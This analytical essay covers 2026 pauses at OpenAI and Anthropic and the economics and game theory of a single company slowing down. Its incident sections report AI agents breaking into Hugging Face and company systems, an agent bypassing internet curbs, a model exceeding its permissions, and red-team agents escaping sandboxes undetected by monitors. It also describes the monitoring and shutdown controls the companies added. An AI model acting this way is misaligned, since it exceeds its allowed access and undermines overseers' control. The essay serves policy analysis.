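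Fable 5 also shows that a compute shortage need not prevent a general release. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic included the model in subscription plans only until 22 June and planned to charge for usage after that, until it had enough capacity to restore it to those plans. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also attributes the change to limited capacity. If hacking had not been a concern, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview in the same way in April, at a high price and with tight limits.

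Subscriptions and usage-based pricing put very different demands on capacity. Thompson cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 subscription buys up to $8,000 worth of Claude use at the normal price. Subscribers therefore have little reason to limit their use, unlike customers who pay for every token.

By the counterfactual test, the answer probably depends on the kind of release. Without the fear of misuse, Anthropic could probably have sold limited access to any paying customer in April or soon after, so safety accounts for most of the nine weeks before such customers got a Mythos-class model. The main reason for doubt is the leaked condition about efficiency, which suggests that the company might have chosen to wait for a cheaper model anyway. For subscribers, the compute shortage alone would very likely have caused the delay, since Anthropic still lacked the capacity to keep Fable 5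 in their plans in June, even though it cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

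## What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop in the second half of 2026?

From July to November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work on new models. Most of these stops followed incidents in which AI agents had entered computer systems without permission, but Anthropic says it postponed its next pretraining run purely as a precaution. Anthropic had also withheld a finished model, Mythos Preview, from the public that spring, but this did not interrupt its training work.

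### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its models depended on during training. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while research teams adapted to the new rules.

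OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, has the fullest list of what stopped. OpenAI had stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then decided workload by workload what could restart. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments, staged attacks on them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

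OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August, but much of it probably took place in July. The company already described it in the past tense on 18 August. It also said that most of the computing for Astra, its upcoming model, went to testing new safeguards between 20 July and 6 August, as one would expect if ordinary RL was paused.

Shutting down a compromised service is ordinary security practice, and OpenAI would probably have done it even without broader concerns about AI. The two-week pause is harder to classify because some RL could not have run anyway while the service was down, and OpenAI has not said how soon training could have restarted under the old rules.

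On 7 August OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking skill in the company's safety framework. It responded by restricting Astra to research environments with stronger security. Work that did not meet the new standard had to wait until staff moved it, and a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

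Before the summer, OpenAI had monitored the training it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now required automated monitoring for all RL and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, its GPT-5.6 model. If the monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

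OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. This extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, unlike the time lost to a two-week pause, which is lost only once. The company also wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained and tested at smaller scale to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. OpenAI has not said when the hold began. It lasted at least ten days, counting from the August announcement, and 39 days if it began with the July shutdown.

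### Where the chips went

OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, it assigned 59.2% fewer chips to RL on Astra-class models and 17.2% more to other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease.

These figures are enough to estimate the overall effect. Suppose Astra-class models had *A* chips before the restrictions and other models had *B*. Then

0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*.

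Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in this comparison, but the total fell by only about 2%, so most of those chips appear to have moved to other work. OpenAI reached the same conclusion without this calculation, and said researchers had told it they were finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

OpenAI paused much of its Astra work to keep a possibly dangerous model behind stronger defences, but hardly any chips were idle that week. Chips were moved to weaker models, which presumably advances the frontier less. In the July shutdown, by contrast, OpenAI reported a real fall in RL computing, and much of what remained went to testing safeguards.

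### The September halt

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got limited access to the internet, which its environment should have prevented. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

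This halt was broader than the two-week pause in the summer, because it covered testing and internal use as well as training. Pretraining probably continued, though this is less clear. The words "with tool-use" may apply to everything in the list, which would probably exclude pretraining because it does not ordinarily involve tools. OpenAI also mentioned only RL and internal inference when it announced the restart. The halt did not include less capable models, and reports do not mention any interruption for customers.

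The agent's escape, which triggered OpenAI's pause, probably happened on 20 September. The Press Trust of India took that date from OpenAI's report. A Fortune headline that month also placed the escape "last weekend", and 20 September 2026 was a Sunday. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. Singh, in a short Reuters report on the restart, dated the escape to 2 September, a Wednesday, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping. That date is probably a typing error for "20".

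The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before news of the pause broke. They may have made the company more willing to stop, but they were weeks old by then, and OpenAI counted the pause from the day of the September escape.

During the halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work trying to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in some of the experiments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses, as well as mistakes in how it had set up its own services. (This exercise required agents to use tools, so either OpenAI exempted it from the halt or the agents ran on less capable models.)

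OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also barred internet access during frontier-model training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw was in a data compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI's disclosure led the tool's maintainers to release corrected versions. Outsiders can see that repair, but not most of the others. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for separate weaknesses they had found.

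OpenAI drew some comfort from the exercise, saying that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open routes that take more effort. Still, the exercise suggests that OpenAI used the time for the stated purpose. In eleven days, it found serious problems that the summer's security work had missed, so more may remain.

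### GPT-6.1 Astra

While the halt was still in force, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This was a release hold, and the reports give no end date. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of September. By 30 November the company had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* mentions for its "high" self-improvement rating. OpenAI may therefore have replaced GPT-6.1 instead of repairing it.

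The stated reason concerns safety, but it also casts doubt on the model as a product. A company that uses an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to change the payroll. The September halt alone could also have made an October launch difficult, because it stopped the tests that OpenAI would normally run before releasing a model. The press reports do not say how long OpenAI expected it to take to fix the problem, or what it thought the cancelled launch would cost.

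### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic reported a similar problem in late July. Some of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which they should have been isolated. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), based on Reuters' reading of the company's prospectus, puts the number at four. Anthropic attributed the failure to a testing partner that had left internet access on, against instructions. It said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

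Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It disclosed the pauses at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some press reports described a wider stop to training, but Anthropic's prospectus, which it had legal reasons to word carefully, refers only to higher-risk environments.

Some of Anthropic's repairs resembled OpenAI's. Nolan reported that Anthropic had built a system that monitors a model as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that began in April, three months before the pauses, so it cannot have been a response to what Anthropic learned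 in July.

Anthropic does not seem to have announced when the external evaluations resumed, and it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If the evaluations were still suspended then, Anthropic released the model with one fewer check than usual on its hacking skills, though the company's own tests may have filled the gap.

Both companies had learned that a model could do real damage before its release, and they attributed the pauses to the break-ins. An open letter may also have helped. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development, and Nolan noted that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

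### One delay of pretraining or two?

On 26 October Anthropic made public the prospectus for its share listing. In the section on risks, according to techtrenches.dev, it disclosed a recent decision to put off the pretraining of a new base model by more than a month, to guard its weights against theft. (A base model is the product of pretraining, before the later stages turn it into something a company can sell.)

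On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Some headlines called this a month-long training pause, which wrongly implied that Anthropic had interrupted a run.

The two statements very probably describe the same delay, as the commentator at techtrenches.dev assumes, though Anthropic does not seem to have said so outright. Both concern the start of pretraining for a new frontier model, and both give the security of the weights as a reason. The lengths are consistent, since six weeks is "more than a month". The dates are too, since a company that planned to start in November could easily have decided by late October to wait.

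The main alternative is that the prospectus described an earlier delay that was already over, for example one that had moved a different run from August to September. Anthropic would then have postponed two pretraining runs within a few months. Amodei was trying to show that his company had given something up for safety, so he would have had good reason to mention both, but he mentioned only one.

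In the essay, Amodei added a second purpose for the delay, improving the model's alignment, which is missing from press accounts of the prospectus. The difference may only reflect the audience, because investors worry about stolen technology and Amodei was writing for people who also worry about how AI behaves. Anthropic may also have begun the delay to protect its weights and later decided to use the time for alignment work.

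The dates are vague but can be narrowed a little. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the run was due to start on 20 November at the earliest, so it was at most ten days late when Amodei published his essay. A run due at the beginning of November would have to be delayed by more than eight weeks to start in January, which "at least six weeks" allows. Either way, if the two delays are the same, Anthropic told investors about it before the original start date.

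Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The reports mention no test that the security or alignment work must pass, so Anthropic will judge for itself when to resume. The Associated Press also reported that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. But in a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wrote that continuing smaller-scale research would let the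 company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### Staff, security and the 14-day wait

Besides changing the start date, Anthropic reassigned staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. By 30 November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that such transfers made this more than a delay. That seems right. Nolan reported that the earlier transfers were indefinite, so they could slow capability research long after pretraining begins. How much they slow it depends on the size of the teams that lost people and on how much of the work Claude can take over.

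Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described that number as representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It started assessing major new training methods before using them, to check whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models.

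One reason the company might want to finish these projects before pretraining rather than during it is that a thief who breaks in partway through a run can take the current weights. Moving the run to a secure cluster later does not undo the theft.

Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. It can use the model sooner for alignment, security and other safety work, once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait.

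Two weeks is still much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent in February checking an early version of Mythos Preview before giving it to staff. If the company trained a frontier model every ten weeks, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research for a fifth of the time. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the newest model's improvements over it. Those improvements are small for a minor update but could be large for a new generation.

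The exemption is sensible because safety researchers need to study a new model early, but it is also where the rule is most likely to fail. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably can count as alignment research, and it usually makes the model more useful too. techtrenches.dev points out that Amodei suggested an outside evaluator could judge such cases but did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of which work used the new model.

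Separately, Anthropic limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to block misuse. Rojas mentions both limits but does not name the models. Neither limit affected products already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had originally planned to start pretraining.

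### After an incident or before one

Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Rumours circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts doubted them. If the delay is the one in the October prospectus, a discovery made in late November cannot have caused it.

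The delay can be preventive and still be related to the summer's incidents. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him of the need to slow down: the Hugging Face break-in and AI speeding up its own development. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, and the delay fits that advice. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Anthropic kept a run from starting rather than halting one.

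A company that pauses after an incident has specific faults to fix. OpenAI could say which weaknesses it had looked for in September, and that it had restarted after fixing them. It was also less free to continue as before, since its agents had broken into another company and investigators were examining the break-in. A preventive delay comes before anyone has been harmed, which is better if the danger is real, but it has no obvious end. Anthropic has to decide how much security is enough for a model that does not exist yet.

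OpenAI's restrictions of 7 August fall between these cases. OpenAI imposed them because of a finding about what Astra could do, but did not say Astra had done it. It kept its largest RL run on hold for both kinds of reason, citing the break-in and the evidence about Astra together.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks. OpenAI's two stops of known length, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, total 25 days, a little over half of six weeks. The hold on the largest run could bring the total closer to six weeks, but it may have overlapped with the two-week pause. A day without RL is also not equivalent to a day's delay to pretraining. The table therefore lists the stops separately and includes only the setbacks that the companies themselves have reported.

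| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | What continued | Condition for resuming | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, between 20 July and 18 August | Some research under new controls | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | "Great cost and delays" to research |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Break-in and evidence about Astra | At least ten days, to 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Same general statement |
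| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Evidence of critical hacking skill, 7 August | Varied by workload | RL on other models | Move to more secure environments | Monitoring adds about 20% to computing |
| OpenAI: RL, testing and internal tool use with its most capable models | Agent reached the internet, 20 September | 11 days, to 1 October | Work on weaker models; probably pretraining | Confidence in additional safeguards | None reported |
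| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its permissions in tests | No end reported | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations | Models reached outside systems | From 23 July; end not reported | Release of new models | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Same incidents | Several weeks | Probably ordinary RL | None reported | General warning about revenue and competition |
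| Anthropic: start of pretraining | None; described as preventive | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research; existing products | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | A "very substantial" loss of time in the race |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Need for more testing | Not reported | Limited internal use | More testing | None reported |
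| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in capability research | None; described as an experiment | 14 days per model | Alignment, security and safety work | End of the 14 days | None reported |

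## What does a company gain and lose by slowing down alone?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei wrote that the company's safety measures had led to "costly delays". A delay can reduce a company's sales and still leave it better off, so an assessment has to count both the losses and the gains.

### The private cost of a delay

The private cost is the cost to the company itself, leaving out any benefit to the public:

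lost revenue + lost lead − value of chips put to other use − gains in reputation, staff retention, security and avoided liability.

A company that delays a new model loses what the model would have earned during the delay, minus the cost of serving it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If a new model increased sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $770 million in revenue and perhaps half that in profit. Existing sales would continue. The asset manager Invesco argued in September that AI companies could keep growing through a slowdown because people and businesses are still adopting the current models.

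A lost lead continues to hurt a company after its late model arrives, mainly because customers who switched to a rival stay there. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which thezvi considered poor for the company and attributed partly to models that had fallen behind in practical quality. Such losses could also be sudden, because two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

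A company that postpones a run can use the chips for other work in the meantime. The net value of doing so is what the chips earn during the delay minus what the company gives up when the run later needs them, so it can be negative.

The other terms are harder to measure. A reputation for caution can win business customers, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Staff who worry about the pace may stay if the company slows down. The security gain is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by what a theft would cost. If six weeks of work makes the loss of a $10 billion model one percentage point less likely, that work is worth $100 million. Avoided liability from lawsuits and fines can be calculated the same way.

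The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, for a six-week delay at two companies.

| Term | Close race | Comfortable lead, shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 400 | 200 |
| Lost lead | 900 | 100 |
| Chips put to other use | −50 | −150 |
| Reputation | −100 | −200 |
| Staff retention | −50 | −100 |
| Security | −100 | −150 |
| Avoided liability | −50 | −50 |
| Private cost | 950 | −350 |

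The company with the comfortable lead makes $350 million by waiting. It would delay even if its managers didn't care about safety, so outsiders can't infer from the delay whether they do. The company in the close race would lose $950 million by waiting. If it waits anyway and has calculated its costs correctly, its managers must value the extra safety at $950 million or more.

Whether a company gains from a delay also depends on its length, because the company gets most of the publicity when it announces the delay but pays the costs every week. If the announcement is worth $300 million and each week costs $50 million net, the company makes money on any delay shorter than six weeks. A company that only wanted the publicity would choose the shortest delay that still made the news.

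### Evidence on what Anthropic lost

The rise in Anthropic's share price is very weak evidence of what the delay cost. The shares gained $14.57 to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly cost or earn. According to techtrenches.dev, the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Rumours of an encryption breakthrough were also circulating. And if the prospectus described the same delay, investors had already known about it for five weeks.

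The prospectus gives better reasons to expect that slowing down would cost money, but no estimate of how much. Anthropic mostly charges for use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default. The New Republic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. thezvi's total of about $800 billion presumably includes other commitments. A company with such bills can't save much by training less, so it has to find paying uses for the chips.

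Anthropic also relies on its models to build their successors, so delaying one model slows later research. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. METR's staff estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). They thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

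Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster but arrives six weeks late. They lose 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 weeks of work at the old speed, or one week at the new speed. If the model doubled their speed, they would lose three weeks at the new speed. The company also releases its product late. A company that expects AI to speed up its research a lot therefore expects to lose more from a delay, and has more reason to avoid one.

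Rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the commentary site Freedom Bunker. Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents from the research firm Artificial Analysis, and programmers are important customers for Anthropic.

The pretraining delay cannot have made Anthropic lose sales to Neon in November, because a model due to start training that month would not have been on sale yet. Anthropic could have lost some sales through its separate hold on the general release of new models, if one of those models was good enough to compete. Showing that Google gained market share would require both companies' sales figures for the fourth quarter, which had not yet ended. The pretraining delay will probably reduce Anthropic's sales in 2027, when its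 next model has to compete with whatever Google is selling by then.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster). The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

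Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

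*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. A larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. To overtake a leader with safety level *s* and a capability lead of *Δ*, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Its chance of success would then be just under *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is not worth the risk if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses less safety when the rival is closer or more hostile. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

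In the third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1.5, which means the best possible team's advantage is 1.5 times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
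| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. A team that knows neither is moderately cautious. Once teams know their own capabilities, telling them about each other's can increase or reduce the risk, as the first two rows show.

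METR's finding that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed could make a rival hurry. But *Racing to the Precipice* models only the effect of information about capability. News that a rival has good safeguards might well have the opposite effect.

The model also assumes that only one team can win and that precautions only slow a team down. Neither assumption fits AI companies very well. Several sell frontier models at once, and a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some safety for their AI to be useful at all. A company that makes its agents more reliable loses time but gains customers, so the model probably exaggerates the pressure to cut corners on ordinary reliability. It applies better to precautions that customers never notice, such as a delay before pretraining.

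### Two games

Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, neither gains on the other and each earns 8. If one races while the other slows, the racer earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each company's result is its earnings minus the harm it expects to suffer from a catastrophe, which is 0 if both slow, 2 if one races and 3 if both race. Each cell shows A's result first.

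| Low expected harm | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B slows, A gets 10 by racing instead of 8, and if B races, A gets 5 instead of 2. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 8 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't change either company's best choice unless somebody can enforce it.

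Now let the companies expect three times as much harm: 6 if one races and 9 if both do.

| High expected harm | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | −2, 6 |
| A races | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B slows, A now does best to slow as well, with 8 instead of 6. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing. This is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate but only if the other will. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks the chance that B will slow is more than one in three. Trust is therefore worth more than enforcement. (If expected harm rose further, to 10 and 15, slowing would be best whatever B did.)

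The profits are identical in both games, and only the fear of catastrophe differs. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that uses a similar idea. The model also lets the players differ, so a leader may want to pause while the company behind it sprints. The company behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. A bigger prize for the winner leaves less room for any agreement.

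Public statements are poor evidence of which game the laboratories are in. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma has an incentive to say that he would slow down if others did, since the offer commits him to nothing until they do. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This does not settle the question either, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both games.

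The games differ in what a company does after a rival has visibly slowed. The company's training schedules from before and after it learned of the slowdown would be good evidence. If it postponed its own run, or planned to once it could verify the rival's pause, that would suggest a stag hunt, whereas moving the run forward to exploit the gap would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

The events of 2026 do not clearly show what a company gains or loses by slowing down alone. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after an agent's escape led OpenAI to halt work on its best models, and Google released Neon after Anthropic had apparently decided to wait. Both launches must have been in preparation since well before the rival slowed down. Companies may also weigh the gains and losses differently, since their leaders fear different amounts of harm.

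### Does a lone pause hand over the lead?

The usual argument against pausing alone is that less careful rivals would take the lead and the world would be no safer. Amodei makes a version of this argument about authoritarian states. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that Amodei believes Anthropic has to stay ahead of the "least cautious actors".

Suppose the leader is *r* weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *D* weeks, while the rival carries on at the same speed. The pause delays the next level of capability by min(*D*, *r*) weeks, whichever company reaches it first. With a lead of twelve weeks, a six-week pause delays it by six weeks and the leader stays in front. With a lead of four weeks, the same pause still delays it by four weeks, but the rival ends up two weeks ahead.

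So a leader can use part of its lead for safety, as the leading team does in *Racing to the Precipice* when it knows how far ahead it is. In practice, a company can't measure its lead to within a few weeks. Amodei estimated in May that his company was one to three months ahead of other American laboratories, so a six-week pause could be shorter or longer than its lead.

The argument also holds only if the rival that takes the lead is less careful. By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would not use up a lead of that size, but those figures are upper limits and the real gap could be smaller. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero doubts that anyone else can catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, OpenAI would benefit most from a pause by Anthropic, and it is debatable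 which of the two is more careful. OpenAI had halted more of its work in 2026 than Anthropic had, but Rodriguez says that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

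A pause may also change what rivals do. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". In one example he has described, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

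The practices in these examples are fairly easy to copy. Matching a six-week delay might set a rival back in a way that admitting an evaluator doesn't. No rival is known to have postponed pretraining in response to Anthropic's announcement, though only a few days had passed by early December. Some opponents of a lone pause add that a company can make such a dramatic gesture only once, and should save it for a specific danger that politicians can understand. They also think a company has more influence while it is at the frontier. thezvi replies that Amodei himself accepts that a company can lead a race to the top from second place.

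Followers may also depend on the leader's advances. They read its papers, hire its staff and train cheaper models on the answers of its best ones (distillation). If half of a follower's progress comes from such sources and the leader produces nothing new for six weeks, the follower gains only about three weeks on it. The follower's slowdown would take time to appear, because rivals can't distil a model until they can use it. It is also likely to be weak for Google and OpenAI, which have large research programmes of their own, and stronger for companies further behind. A lone pause would therefore slow the distant rivals Amodei worries about more than the close ones.

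### Stored progress

Another objection is that a pause delays progress only briefly. Chips keep arriving and researchers keep having ideas, so when training resumes the company soon makes up the lost time, perhaps with a larger and less predictable jump in capabilities.

A company makes up little of the lost time from the chips it adds during a short pause. If its supply doubles every year, it has about 8% more chips after six weeks. Using all the extra chips would shorten a thirteen-week training run to twelve weeks, recovering one of the six weeks lost. The company can recover more by testing ideas at small scale during the pause, though in Anthropic's case Amodei expected this to make up for far less than the whole delay.

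Computing time can't be stored, so a company can't recover an hour that a chip spends serving customers or sitting idle. It can save any money it earned in that hour and buy more computing later, but only if somebody has capacity to sell.

The objection is more serious for long pauses. After two years, a company whose chip supply doubled annually would have four times as many chips. Its next model could be much more capable than its last, with no intermediate models to show people what goes wrong. But most of the chips and ideas behind that model would have arrived without the pause, so the company would move back towards its old schedule without getting ahead of it, and safety research would have had two more years. The case for a long pause is therefore stronger if the company also limits how fast it scales up afterwards, or if construction slows too. Invesco saw no sign of construction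 slowing in September, when it counted nearly $520 billion in infrastructure commitments that Anthropic still had.

### Investors, staff and the corporate form

Public shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to hurry. Olson reports that the founders were to keep 50.1% of the votes after the share listing, and that a trust set up to protect the company's safety mission chooses most of the directors. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them, which would leave it unable to slow the company against their wishes. thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

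Investors can still pressure the company by selling its shares. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of staff shares. Anthropic had plenty of cash in the autumn and then raised $81 billion in its listing, so it doesn't need investors' approval for a six-week delay, though it might for a long one. Olson notes that in the last quarter covered by the prospectus, Anthropic's computing costs grew faster than its revenue for the first time.

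Not all investors want speed, either. The Morningstar analyst treats failures by AI agents as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. An investor who agrees should accept some delay to avoid such failures. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the Wharton professor David Hsu says shareholders face a conflict because Anthropic asks them to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

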